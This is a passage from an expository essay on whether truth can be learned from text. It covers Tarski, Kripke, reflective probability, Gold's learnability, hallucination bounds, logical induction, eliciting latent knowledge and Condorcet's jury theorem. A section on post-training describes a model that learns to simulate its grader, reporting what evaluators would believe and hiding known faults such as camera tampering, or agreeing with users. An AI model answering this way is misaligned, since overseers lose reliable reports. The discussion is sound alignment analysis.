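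They can't both hold. The construction of λ relies only on facts about spelling, which arithmetic can verify, so the mistake must be the assumption that the language had such a predicate. This is Tarski's undefinability theorem. In *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic*, Saitou and a co-author (2026) prove the version for arithmetic in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. They also note that arithmetic can define truth for sentences up to any fixed level of logical complexity, but no single definition can cover every level.

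A stronger metalanguage can define truth for arithmetic, so the theorem doesn't show that truth is indefinable or incoherent. Defining truth for that metalanguage requires an even stronger language, and so on without end.

English is harder to fit into this picture because it has one word "true", which people apply to English sentences, including sentences that contain it. Tarski thought that English has no exact structure, because nobody can say precisely which strings of words are sentences or which sentences we may assert. He concluded that the question of whether English is consistent has no exact meaning. Most philosophers wanted an account of the ordinary word. *An Observation about Truth* (Kashtan, 2017) defends Tarski's levels but acknowledges that philosophers now generally reject them, mainly for this reason. *Truth and meaningfulness* (Weaver, 2025) instead limits the schema to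 meaningful sentences. On Weaver's account, we can't establish that the liar sentence, which denies its own truth, is meaningful, so we aren't in a position to ask whether it is true. To do this, he gives up the rule of ordinary logic that, for every statement, either it or its negation holds.

### A truth predicate that grows by stages

Saul Kripke's *Outline of a Theory of Truth* (1975) shows one way a language can contain its own truth predicate. It drops the assumption that every sentence is true or false, and defines truth recursively in stages.

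At stage 0, the word "true" is undefined for every sentence. Sentences without that word get their values from the facts, so "Snow is white" is true. A sentence whose value depends on the word "true" has no value yet. If A has no value, neither does "not A", but "A or B" is true as soon as one part is true, and "A and B" is false as soon as one part is false. At stage 1, the word "true" applies to the sentences that were true at stage 0 and fails to apply to those that were false. We then evaluate all the sentences again, use the results for stage 2, and continue in the same way. Four sentences show how this works.

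| Sentence | Stage 0 | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | All later stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1) "Snow is white" is true. | no value | true | true | true |
| (2) Sentence (1) is true. | no value | no value | true | true |
| (3) Sentence (3) is true. | no value | no value | no value | no value |
| (4) Sentence (4) is not true. | no value | no value | no value | no value |

Sentence (4), the liar, can get a value at a given stage only if "true" already applies, or already fails to apply, to it. That requires sentence (4) to have had a value at an earlier stage. So there can be no first stage at which it has a value, and it never gets one.

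The same reasoning applies to sentence (3), except that we can declare it either true or false at the start and the next evaluation will give it the same value. If we declare a value for the liar, the next evaluation reverses it. Kripke calls a sentence grounded if it gets a value in the basic process, and paradoxical if no consistent way of starting gives it one, so sentence (3) is neither grounded nor paradoxical.

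Later stages add values but never reverse them, because filling a gap never changes a result that the rules for "not", "and" and the other logical words have already given. After all the stages with finite numbers, we can pool their results and carry on. Some sentences get a value only this way, such as one that says "true" applies to every sentence in the endless series "Snow is white", "'Snow is white' is true", and so on. The language has only so many sentences, so at some stage nothing new gets a value. Kripke calls this stage a fixed point. There, "true" applies to exactly the sentences that come out true.

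Tarski's theorem still stands, because it assumed that every sentence is either true or false. At the fixed point the liar is not true, but nobody can say so within the language, because the sentence needed to say it is the liar itself, which has no truth value. Kripke had to say it in a stronger metalanguage, and admitted that the "ghost of the Tarski hierarchy" remains.

He also showed that paradox can depend on facts outside a sentence. Suppose Jones's only statement about Watergate is that most of Nixon's assertions about it are false. Nixon asserts that everything Jones says about Watergate is true, and of Nixon's other assertions about it, half are true and half are false. Then Jones's statement is true if and only if it is false. Nothing in its wording shows this, and neither man need know it, so a learner couldn't identify such cases from the form of the sentences alone.

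### What examples of the schema teach

Kripke introduces his stages by imagining that we explain the word "true" to somebody who doesn't know it. We tell them that they may call a sentence true exactly when they may assert the sentence itself. Since they are already willing to assert that snow is white, they can call "Snow is white" true, and from there they can work up to sentences like (1) and (2). The rule teaches them how to use the word, but it relies on opinions they already hold. Tarski made the same point about his definition. It implies that anyone who asserts that snow is white must also be ready to assert that "Snow is white" is true, but it implies nothing about when we may assert that snow is white.

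A language model can largely meet this demand by giving the same probability to a sentence and to the claim that the sentence is true. A model trained on the 1890 corpus might give 95% probability both to "Light travels through an aether" and to the claim that this sentence is true. It would then meet the schema even though light does not travel through an aether.

For sentences that don't themselves contain the word "true", a learner can't derive any new conclusion about snow, light or the moons of Mars from more examples of Tarski's schema. Whatever these things are like, every example holds if we apply "true" to "Snow is white" exactly when snow is white, and treat the other sentences the same way. The examples therefore rule out no possibility about snow, light or the moons of Mars.

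A corpus teaches more about the word "true" than matched pairs of sentences do, though. Kemp discusses the American philosopher W. V. Quine's observation about what people say when science abandons a belief. When physicists gave up the belief that light rays are straight, people said that, to their surprise, it hadn't been true after all. Nobody concluded that the rays had stopped being straight. A model that has read many such corrections can learn that a claim may have general support and still not be true. It could learn from its texts to use "true" for something other than agreement, even if it can't tell which of the claims they now agree on are false.

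Tarski observed that the instances of the schema, added to ordinary arithmetic, let us prove that each theorem is true, one at a time, but not that every theorem is true. His recursive definition lets us prove such general statements. But a language model isn't limited to what it can prove. It can guess the general statement from many cases or learn it from a logic textbook, so this limit of the schema matters less for a learner than for a logician who wants a definition.

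Deflationists would say that nothing important is missing. Horwich (1998), in *Truth*, holds that truth is "entirely captured by the initial triviality", meaning his own version of the schema. On this view, a learner that handles the instances correctly has the concept of truth, and anything else it lacks is knowledge of subjects such as physics or astronomy. A survey that Tarski mentions gives this some support, because ordinary speakers seem to have the schema without having any theory of truth. In one group of people, only 15% agreed that to them "true" meant "agreeing with reality", while 90% agreed that "it is snowing" is true if and only if it is snowing.

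Kemp replies that Quine and Tarski needed "true" mainly for generalisations, which the schema alone doesn't supply, though he notes that some recent authors disagree. If Horwich is right, it would be fairly easy for a model to have the concept of truth, but having it wouldn't improve the 1890 model's judgement about the aether.

### Does undefinability limit trained models?

The undefinability theorem has one direct consequence for trained models. A model with fixed weights and a fixed way of choosing its answers is a computer program, and the language of arithmetic can describe what any program does. If such a model labelled every sentence of arithmetic correctly, then "the program labels this sentence true" would define arithmetical truth in the language of arithmetic, and the theorem rules that out. So every such model gives a wrong label, or no label, to some sentence of arithmetic. (Whether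 a learner that goes on revising its labels for ever could do better is a question for the theory of learning.)

The same holds for probabilities. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) considers probability functions over a language that contains arithmetic, in a framework where the actual numbers determine which arithmetical sentences are true. The language of arithmetic can't define any such function, because the definition would give us a definition of truth. Gaifman and Snir, who devised the framework, suggested requiring definability only for the empirical part of the language, but according to the paper, this abandons the richer sentences that were the reason for including arithmetic. Still, the theorem poses no obstacle for sentences about moons and medicines, which belong to the empirical part.

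This consequence applies to every procedure that could be written as a program, so it isn't specific to learning from texts. It also holds only if sentences can be arbitrarily complex. There are finitely many sentences of up to a thousand words, so some program labels all the arithmetical ones among them correctly, if only by storing a list of answers, though nobody may ever know the right list. Even some infinite languages have a known algorithm. Tarski found one that decides every sentence in a standard language for adding, multiplying and comparing real numbers. The consequence also doesn't affect whether a model can recognize ordinary facts, such as that Mars has a moon.

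Majumdar (2026), in *Diminishing Returns in Expanding Generative Models and Gödel–Tarski–Löb Limits*, concludes more broadly that unsolved tasks remain however far generative systems expand. He considers a series of increasingly capable systems and treats the reasoning component of each as a formal theory, meaning a set of axioms and everything provable from them. He assumes that a program could list the axioms, that the theory never contradicts itself, and that it includes enough arithmetic. A system solves an arithmetical sentence if its theory proves the sentence or its negation. J. Barkley Rosser published a theorem in 1936 showing that every theory that meets these assumptions leaves some arithmetical sentence undecided, so every system in the series leaves some task unsolved.

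This proof relies only on Rosser's theorem, though Majumdar lists Tarski's theorem, and one by Martin Löb about what a theory can prove about its own proofs, as further sources of unsolved tasks. The reasoning as written also has a gap. Majumdar defines a solved task broadly, as one for which the system produces a valid solution. He notes that the sentences the theory decides are a subset of the solved tasks, and infers that a sentence outside the subset is not a solved task. That doesn't follow, because the subset may not include every solved task. The argument works only if proof in the theory is the only way to solve an arithmetical task. But a language model often gives a correct answer without proving it, and its truth judgement is that answer, or the probabilities or internal states behind it.

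The assumptions about the reasoning component fit formal systems much better than they fit trained models. Nobody can identify a language model's axioms, and models contradict themselves. The small model that Villuri and colleagues tested, for instance, accepted valid and invalid arguments alike. In ordinary logic, a theory that contradicts itself proves every sentence, so Rosser's theorem doesn't apply to it. The argument applies best to a model that may assert only what a proof checker accepts from a fixed set of axioms. Even then, the next system in the series could have an extra axiom that decides the sentence the previous system couldn't.

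Majumdar's title comes from a separate theorem, that the gains from expansion must shrink towards zero. He assumes that the mix of tasks stays fixed and that a larger system can still solve whatever a smaller one could. The share of tasks solved then never falls and cannot exceed 100%, so the gains must approach zero. The theorem would also hold for systems that eventually solved nearly every task.

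Other recent papers use related arguments. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that no sound theory with listable axioms contains a formula that correctly picks out the agents with artificial general intelligence, because the formula could be used to decide a question that the paper has already shown to be undecidable. That limits what a theory can prove about agents but leaves open what the agents can find out about the world. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) instead takes any list of models and constructs a set of correct answers that differs somewhere from each model's answers, so every model on the list makes mistakes. The paper acknowledges that this requires a ground truth defined independently of the models. The argument assumes that what is true differs from what a model outputs, so it can't be a reason to doubt that difference.

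### Probabilities that describe themselves

Kripke avoided the contradiction by leaving some sentences without a value. In 2013 Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász found another way to avoid it, using probabilities. In *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley announced the result as a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem.

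They considered a function P that gives a probability to every sentence of a language that includes a symbol for P. Ideally P would be certain of its own exact values, but a variant of the liar paradox prevents this. Let G be the sentence "P gives G a probability below 1". If P gives G a probability below 1, then P should be certain of that. But that is what G states, so P should give G probability 1, which is a contradiction. If P instead gives G probability 1, then P should be certain of that too, and so certain that G is false, which is also a contradiction.

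Their solution was to require certainty about ranges and not about exact values:

$$a < P(\varphi) < b \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; P\big(a < P(\ulcorner \varphi \urcorner) < b\big) = 1$$

for every sentence φ and all fractions a and b. If P gives a sentence the probability 0.7, it must be certain that the value lies between 0.699 and 0.701, and also between 0.699999 and 0.700001, but it needn't be certain that the value is exactly 0.7. The error can be as small as we like, but it can't be zero. G can now have probability 1. P is certain that its probability for G is above 0.999, and above any other fraction short of 1, while also being certain that it is below 1. The four authors proved that some consistent assignment of probabilities meets this condition for every sentence at once, though their proof gives no way to calculate one.

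The condition only links what P implies about its own probabilities to what those probabilities are. It doesn't require P to give high probabilities to true sentences about anything else. For example, a function that started from the physics of 1890 could give a high probability to the false claim that the aether exists, and still describe that probability almost perfectly.

Later work found that even the self-description has drawbacks. *Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* proves that every P of this kind puts all of its probability on non-standard models of arithmetic, which obey the axioms of arithmetic but contain numbers beyond the ordinary ones. The sentence G suggests why, since no ordinary number is above 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on forever but below 1. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* shows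 that P must give zero probability to its own coherence combined with a version of the condition stated in its own language, although the condition holds when we state it about P from outside. *How to express self-referential probability* extends Kripke's construction to sentences about probability.

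## Can truth be learned from examples?

Tarski's rules determine whether long sentences are true once the simple truths are given, and a learner has to get those from examples. Suppose a teacher gives a learner statements correctly labeled "true" or "false", and the learner looks for a rule that will label new ones. It might learn to say "true" when a statement is true, or to say "true" when most texts assert it. The table compares these two rules on six statements, using the corpus from 1890.

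| Statement | Is it true? | Do most texts of 1890 assert it? |
|---|---|---|
| Water contains hydrogen. | yes | yes |
| The moon is smaller than the earth. | yes | yes |
| The sun goes round the earth. | no | no |
| Iron is lighter than water. | no | no |
| Light travels through an aether. | no | yes |
| One chemical element can turn into another. | yes | no |

The first four rows fit both rules, and so would a million more rows like them. Only the last two rows distinguish between the rules. The teacher would have needed to know that there is no aether and that radioactive elements turn into other elements to label those two correctly in 1890. Scientists worked out both facts only later.

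Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, leads to the same conclusion. Let T be the hypothesis that the labels follow truth, C the hypothesis that they follow the consensus in the data, and D the labelled examples. Then

$$\frac{P(T \mid D)}{P(C \mid D)} = \frac{P(T)}{P(C)} \times \frac{P(D \mid T)}{P(D \mid C)}$$

If both hypotheses predict every label in D, the last fraction equals 1, and the learner's relative confidence in them doesn't change. Any preference for truth over agreement has to come from something other than these examples, such as a tendency to choose simple hypotheses.

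The American philosopher Nelson Goodman made this problem famous in the 1950s with the invented word "grue". A thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a chosen future date, say 1 January 2100, or if it is blue and no one examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the two claims imply different colors for any emerald first examined on or after that date.

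Goodman argued that whether a word's definition mentions a date depends on the words we start with, so the date in the definition of "grue" doesn't show that "grue" is artificial. The word "bleen" is the reverse of "grue" and covers blue things examined before 2100 and green things not examined by then. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to mention the date to define "green". Goodman thought we expect future emeralds to be green because people have long used "green", and not "grue", to make predictions.

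Agreement is a more serious rival to truth than grue is to green, because "most texts assert it" is a natural rule that doesn't depend on an arbitrary date. And if past use decides between rules, a language model's past use may favour agreement, since pretraining adjusts the model to match how often texts assert things.

### Learning from true statements alone

Most of a corpus carries no labels, so the learner has only the statements themselves. Assume for now that they are all true. In 1967 the computer scientist E. Mark Gold set out a standard way to ask what such a learner could achieve, which *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) restates in modern terms. There is a numbered list of candidates L₁, L₂, L₃ and so on, each of them a set of statements. One of these sets, K, contains exactly the true statements. The learner receives the members of K one at a time, in any order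 and with any repetitions, as long as every member turns up eventually. After the nth statement it guesses a candidate, number iₙ. It *identifies K in the limit* if there is some point n* such that

$$i_n = i_{n-1} \quad\text{and}\quad L_{i_n} = K \qquad \text{for all } n > n^*$$

The learner may make many wrong guesses, and it needn't detect when a guess is right. But it must eventually reach the right guess and keep it, whichever candidate is K and whatever order the statements come in.

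Even this generous standard is often impossible to meet. Suppose the only statements are "the comet returns at least once", "the comet returns at least twice", and so on. The candidates are that it returns exactly once, exactly twice, and so on, or that it returns forever. A hostile teacher can defeat any learner.

1. The teacher repeats "at least once" until the learner guesses "exactly once". The learner must guess this eventually, or it would fail in the case where the comet does return exactly once.
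2. The teacher then adds "at least twice" and repeats it until the learner guesses "exactly twice".
3. The teacher continues in this way without end.

The resulting list contains every statement, so it is a correct list for a comet that returns for ever. But the learner has changed its guess infinitely often and never settled on "for ever". A learner that guesses "for ever" from the start also fails, because if the comet returns only three times, every true statement the learner receives will fit its guess and nothing will correct it. *On Characterizations for Language Generation* notes that identification is impossible even for the collection of all regular languages, the sets of strings that a machine with a fixed, finite memory can recognise.

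Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, connect Gold's problem to detecting hallucinations, the plausible falsehoods that a model generates. Their detector receives the members of K one by one, and can check whether any given statement belongs to a given candidate or is among the model's possible outputs. It must eventually settle on the right answer to whether the model ever produces anything outside K. They prove that such a detector exists for a collection of candidates if and only if some learner can identify every candidate in the limit.

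The easy half of the proof builds a detector from a learner. Once the learner has settled on K, the detector compares the model's outputs with K one at a time and finds any falsehood among them. The other half builds a learner from a detector. The learner drops any candidate that lacks a true statement when that statement appears on the list. This never removes candidates that contain all the truths and some falsehoods, like "for ever" in the comet example. So the learner gives each surviving candidate to the detector as though it were the output of a language model. The detector eventually rejects those that contain falsehoods, and the learner guesses the first candidate that remains.

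Labelled falsehoods remove the obstacle. If the detector receives every possible statement with a correct label, it only has to look for a statement labelled "false" that the model could output. Karbasi and colleagues prove that this works for every collection of candidates that can be put in a numbered list, and they take this as theoretical support for expert feedback in post-training. But this detector doesn't generalise at all. It has to wait until the particular falsehood appears with its label, which might take longer than anyone can wait. It also needs correct labels, and experts can get them wrong, as they would have in 1890 by labelling the existence of the aether "true".

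The impossibility result depends on the fact that no statement in the comet example can deny another. Ordinary texts contain denials as well as assertions. Suppose that, for every statement, each candidate contains either the statement or its denial but never both. Then a list of all the truths also reveals all the falsehoods, since including "the comet does not return at least four times" is equivalent to labelling "the comet returns at least four times" false. No candidate can contain all the truths and a falsehood too, because the falsehood's denial is already among the truths. A learner could then succeed by always guessing the first candidate that fits everything so far. Actual texts lack many of these denials, because people seldom deny something unless somebody has believed it.

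Writing true sentences is easier than judging whether a given sentence is true. Karbasi and colleagues cite a theorem by Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan about a learner that only has to produce new members of K, without identifying K. When every candidate is infinite, some learner can always do this eventually, even for collections where identification is impossible. The learner can keep to statements that belong to many candidates, whereas judging truth requires an answer for any statement a user brings.

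All these theorems assume that the texts contain no errors. If the list includes a false sentence such as "light travels through an aether", the learner is trying to identify what people write rather than what is true, and the closer it gets to that target, the more firmly it will include the false sentence.

### Facts that appear only once

Even an error-free corpus leaves many facts out. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, distinguish systematic facts from arbitrary ones. A learner can work out from the rules of arithmetic that 572 is less than 120,523, even if no text mentions the pair. No rule gives a novel's publication year. A model can learn that *The Shining* appeared in 1977, for example, only if its training texts repeat that fact (*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, 2026).

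Kalai and Vempala use a method dating back to Alan Turing to estimate how many arbitrary facts are missing from a corpus. Suppose a naturalist catches 100 butterflies, and 20 of them belong to species that she has caught only once. Turing's method gives about a 20% chance that the next butterfly will belong to a species she hasn't caught. Similarly, if 20% of the birthdays in a corpus appear exactly once, about 20% of the birthdays in further texts of the same kind would be new.

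A pretrained model imitates such texts, and they state birthdays with confidence. So the model will also state birthdays it has never met, at about the rate at which new ones appear in the texts, and with 365 dates to choose from it will nearly always be wrong. The argument requires the model to be calibrated, which means roughly that its probabilities match actual frequencies, like a forecaster whose "30% chance of rain" comes before rain 30% of the time. Kalai and colleagues extended the result to models that answer questions and may say "I don't know". With probability at least 99%,

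$$\text{error rate} \;\ge\; s - \frac{2}{m} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

Here N is the number of training examples, and s is the share of them that answer a question that appears only once in the training data. m is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is.

For birthdays, m is 364. If s is 20% and N is 100 million, the second term is about 0.5% and the third about 1.5%, so a perfectly calibrated model must err on at least 18% of birthday questions. With a million examples, the third term grows to nearly 12% and the minimum error rate falls to about 8%. With ten thousand examples, the formula guarantees no minimum. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated algorithm whose error rate, for 100 million examples, would almost certainly be no higher than about 20.1%, so the bound is close to the best possible when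 there is plenty of data. In practice the relationship is looser. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) found in experiments that the size of each effect varied greatly with the model and the data, so it draws only qualitative conclusions.

Kalai and colleagues also relate these errors directly to judgements of truth. They count a statement as valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability, and they apply this test to a mixture of half valid statements and half random errors. The model's rate of generating errors is at least about twice the test's misclassification rate. For birthdays that no text mentions, the test can do little better than chance.

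Neither result makes false statements inevitable. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system could look up a fixed set of questions in a database, do sums with a calculator, and otherwise say "I don't know". Such a system would never state a falsehood, but it would be badly calibrated as a model of text. Ordinary pretraining instead improves calibration, because doing so lowers the penalty for wrong predictions.

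In Kalai and Vempala's theorem, as Das and Srivastava (2026) explain in *Innovation*, a "fact" is any statement that the source of the texts has some chance of producing, and a hallucination is any other statement. For a model trained on Wikipedia, everything in Wikipedia is a fact. In the corpus from 1890, the existence of the aether would be a fact, and a model that denied it might be hallucinating. Das and Srivastava also prove that, under similar assumptions, a model that gives much probability to statements outside its training data will very probably hallucinate, however large the corpus. But one of those assumptions is that all unseen statements are equally likely to be facts. This is reasonable for birthdays but not for arithmetic, where seen examples are a good guide to unseen ones.

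Neither a learner that aims at truth nor one that aims at agreement can learn a birthday that no text mentions. These bounds measure missing information, so they don't favour either rule. The aether is a different kind of failure, because the texts discuss it at length.

### Procedures that may change their mind

The undefinability theorem implies that no fixed program labels every sentence of arithmetic correctly. A learner that keeps revising its labels is more powerful than a fixed program, and Putnam (1965), in *Trial and Error Predicates and the Solution to a Problem of Mostowski*, worked out how much more. (Gold published the same idea in the same issue of the journal, as "limiting recursion".)

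Putnam imagined a machine that receives a number and prints an endless series of "yes" or "no" answers. It may change its answer finitely many times, but from some point on it must always give the correct one, even if no one can tell when that point has come. He called a property a *trial and error predicate* if some machine can decide in this way, for every number, whether the number has that property.

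Some questions that no ordinary program can always answer become answerable in this sense. The best known is whether a given computer program will ever stop running. A trial-and-error machine runs the program and outputs "no" until the program stops, then outputs "yes". It changes its answer at most once, and its final answer is always right. But while the program is still running, even after a thousand years, the "no" might be wrong.

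This is close to Peirce's account of inquiry, in which investigators correct themselves until they reach an opinion that will last, but have no sign that they have reached it. Putnam described such properties as decidable by "empirical" means.

Even so, arithmetical truth lies out of reach. Suppose a machine of this kind could decide it. Let f(n, t) be the machine's answer at step t about the sentence with code number n, with 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". Then

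$$\text{sentence } n \text{ is true} \;\Longleftrightarrow\; \exists y\, \forall z \ge y:\; f(n, z) = 1$$

The right-hand side is true if the answer is always "yes" from some step y onwards. Since a program computes f, the language of arithmetic can express this condition. The condition would then define arithmetical truth in that language, which Tarski's theorem rules out. So for any such machine there is a sentence of arithmetic on which it either settles on the wrong answer or never settles.

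Putnam also showed that a trial-and-error machine can decide a property exactly when both the property and its opposite can be written in the form "there is a number a such that, for every number b, …", where a program can check whatever fills the gap. Such a machine cannot decide whether a program stops on *every* possible input. So for any ideal inquirer who works by computation alone, there are mathematical truths on which their final opinion would be wrong or would never form, however long they continued.

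### Betting on sentences before anyone proves them

A learner that can't get everything right may still learn a great deal. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that gives a probability to every sentence of a formal language and revises these probabilities each day. A slower process publishes theorems as it proves them, and the algorithm has to use them to judge the sentences that have not yet been proved.

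The algorithm treats its probability for each sentence as the market price of a share that is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. If the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at 50 cents forever, a trader could buy one share a day and, once the proof appeared, make 50 cents on each. A trader exploits the market if its possible gains are unlimited while its possible losses stay below some fixed amount. The *logical induction criterion* requires that no trader who can calculate its trades reasonably quickly can exploit the market.

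Traders can profit without waiting for a proof of any single sentence. Suppose the published theorems show that A or B is true, but not which, and that A costs 20 cents and B costs 30. A trader who buys ten shares of each spends $5 and is sure to hold shares worth at least $10. The prices of A and B must add up to at least $1 to prevent this. As *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains, a market that paid out only on proofs would estimate which sentences are provable. Garrabrant and colleagues instead value a trader's shares in every situation consistent with the theorems so far. This makes the probabilities of a sentence and its negation add up to 1 in the end, even when neither has a proof.

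This requirement implies that each price converges, because otherwise a trader could buy whenever the price was low and sell whenever it was high. It also implies that the probability of every theorem approaches 1, and the probability of every sentence that the theorems refute approaches 0.

The algorithm can learn to predict some facts long before they can be proved by computation. For example, a program might take an enormously long time to run but always print 0, 1 or 2, though no general proof of this exists. Running it on any particular input would eventually prove that the output is one of these. The algorithm learns the pattern from the early cases, and from some day on it gives a high probability to each new output being 0, 1 or 2, long before the run finishes. Where it can find no pattern, as perhaps with a distant digit of π, it learns to give each possible digit a probability of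 about 10%.

Here the algorithm learns truths from examples and goes well beyond repeating them. This doesn't conflict with Putnam's limit, because the algorithm's probabilities for sentences that the axioms leave undecided stay strictly between 0 and 1 forever. Yet each of these sentences is either true or false if it is about ordinary whole numbers.

The success also depends on whether the published sentences are true. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a suitable algorithm exists for any publishing process, and their proof doesn't require the sentences to be true. If the process published false but consistent statements, the prices would converge on those. The paper also deals only with questions that reasoning alone can settle, which excludes how a coin landed or whether there is an aether. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "ultimately impractical", because it uses far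 too much computing time and gives no useful guarantee of how soon it will be right.

### A learner that copies its grader

In post-training, the examples do have labels, or at least grades. Even if every grade is correct, the model might not learn to answer truthfully. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes such a case. A model predicts what a set of cameras will show, and a planning program uses the predictions to choose actions that lead to good-looking results. Some actions would tamper with the cameras so that everything looked fine whatever had happened. The model's internal states may contain the information that somebody has tampered with the cameras, and the problem is to train it to report this when asked.

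Two very different models could do equally well in such training. A "direct translator" reports what the model's own internal states represent, while a "human simulator" reports what a person who saw only the camera pictures would believe. The two give the same answers as long as the graders can check them. When the cameras mislead the graders, which is when people most need the truth, the two models give different answers.

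Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalize this worry as a theorem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the one the model considers most likely. Under suitable conditions, honest and truthful answers are the same for a model that is capable enough and has enough information. A model trained only on the texts of 1890 could honestly but incorrectly say that the aether exists.

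One of their examples is a model that learns to judge whether computer code is correct from the verdicts of a human engineer. In training the engineer's verdicts are always right, but some code contains faults too subtle for the engineer to find. The theorem has these premises:

- The model gets full marks when its answer matches the evaluator's best guess, and no marks otherwise.
- The evaluator makes no mistakes in the training situations, but would make some in at least one other situation.
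- The training procedure is *indifferent* between models that perform perfectly in training. For all the developers know, it may produce any one of them.

Friedl and colleagues prove that training may produce a model that simulates the evaluator instead of an honest one. They compare the goal of giving the true answer with the goal of giving the evaluator's answer. The evaluator is right in every training situation, so the same answers are best for both goals. A model that pursues the second goal therefore gets full marks, and a training procedure that is indifferent between the goals may produce it. When this model evaluates code that fools the engineer, it repeats the engineer's mistake, even if it has the information to find the fault. The two goals correspond to green and grue, and the code that fools the engineer corresponds to the emeralds first examined after 2100.

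The "impossibility" in the title applies only to certainty. The theorem shows that developers cannot be certain of getting an honest model, but it gives no probability of getting a dishonest one. By the same reasoning, developers who wanted a simulator could not be certain of getting one either, since an honest model would also earn full marks. The result depends almost entirely on the premise that training is indifferent, and whether real training is indifferent is an empirical question. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the model and its developers divide the world into the same variables, which leaves out the further difficulty of a model whose concepts don't match ours.

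They prove a stronger result for evaluators who make mistakes during training. If the mistakes follow a pattern that the model can learn, then *every* model that performs perfectly in training is a simulator, because matching the evaluator's mistakes scores higher than correcting them. For example, a panel of physicists grading answers in 1890 would have marked down every denial of the aether, a pattern that a model could easily have learned. Mistakes with no pattern needn't have this effect, since the true answer can remain the model's best guess at what the evaluator will say.

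### Might simplicity favour truth?

Neural networks tend to learn some rules more readily than others, so real training may favor one rule over another even when both fit the examples. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) describes how this might help a model learn what is true. Experiments suggest that networks fit simple patterns earlier in training than complicated ones. For a model that already represents how the world is, "say what is so" might be a simpler rule than "say what is so, except where this grader goes wrong". The paper also cites earlier experiments in which a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels corrected some of the weaker model's errors.

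But it corrected only some of them. Harris and colleagues point out that a systematic error can also be simple. "Agree with the user" is a very short rule, and it scores well if graders like agreement.

The simulator could also be the simpler of the two in general. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses cases where working out what a person would believe is both simpler and faster than translating a complicated internal state into ordinary language. One suggested remedy was to reward models whose answers depend more sensitively on that internal state. But a simulator could earn this reward by using the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the many stories that fit the camera pictures. A language model may also have had more practice at working out what a grader would say than at anything else, because pretraining consists of predicting what people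 write.

Harris and colleagues tried to use this skill instead of suppressing it. They trained a small model to judge proposed answers to one-digit additions, with a reward that often favoured accepting wrong answers. Each question came with a description of how easily the grader could be swayed. At test time, the description was of a grader who could not be swayed at all, which had never appeared in training. The model's accuracy averaged 74%, compared with about 52% for models trained without the descriptions, though three of the nine runs hardly improved. This is encouraging, but some training examples, like the last two rows of the table, rewarded the model more for rejecting the user's wrong answer than for agreeing with it.

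The other way to avoid the theorem's conclusion is to use a model's internal states in training, since the theorem covers only training that depends on the model's behaviour. An honest model and a simulator can give the same answer to every training question but compute it differently. Developers who could see that difference could reject the simulator, so training would no longer treat the two models alike. Friedl and colleagues mention feedback from interpretability, the study of what models' internal states represent, as a direction for future work.

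But developers would first have to know which internal pattern represents truth and which represents the grader's opinion. A probe trained on statements like the first four rows of the table could have learned either one, and methods that search the internal states without labels could also find either one. To find out which pattern a probe follows, developers need statements that they know the grader, or most of the texts, got wrong.

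## When is agreement among sources evidence of truth?

A learner that only follows agreement will be right most of the time if its sources are usually right. But sources can all be wrong together, as physicists were about the aether. The strength of agreement as evidence depends on how often each source is right and how often the sources make the same mistakes.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published the basic result in 1785. The sources could be jurors, witnesses or web pages. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) sets out his assumptions:

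- There are two possible answers, one of them correct, and each source picks one.
- Every source has the same probability p of being right, and p is above one half.
- The sources are independent, so one source being right makes it neither more nor less likely that another is.

The theorem states that the majority is then more likely to be right the more sources there are, and that its probability of being right approaches 100%. For an odd number n of sources,

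$$P(\text{majority right}) = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

Each term is the probability that exactly k sources are right. With 11 sources that are each right 60% of the time, exactly six are right with probability 22.1%, exactly seven with probability 23.6%, and so on up to eleven. The table gives the totals, and the totals for sources that are right 40% of the time.

| Each source is right | Majority of 11 is right | Majority of 101 is right |
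|---|---|---|
| 60% of the time | 75.3% | 97.9% |
| 40% of the time | 24.7% | 2.1% |

The second row mirrors the first because a source that is right 40% of the time is wrong 60% of the time. Adding more of these sources makes the majority almost certain to be wrong. Someone who sees only the votes can't tell which row applies.

The theorem assumes that one answer is correct regardless of how anyone votes, so agreement serves as evidence of truth rather than as its definition.

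The figures in the table are averages over all the ways the vote might go. Once we have seen the vote, only the margin matters, as *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) points out. If the two answers were equally likely beforehand and the majority wins by d votes, it is right with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{d}}$$

Fourteen advisers who are each right 70% of the time produce a correct majority about 94% of the time. But if they split 8 to 6, the majority has only an 84.5% chance of being right, the same as if only two advisers had voted and they had agreed.

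### Shared errors

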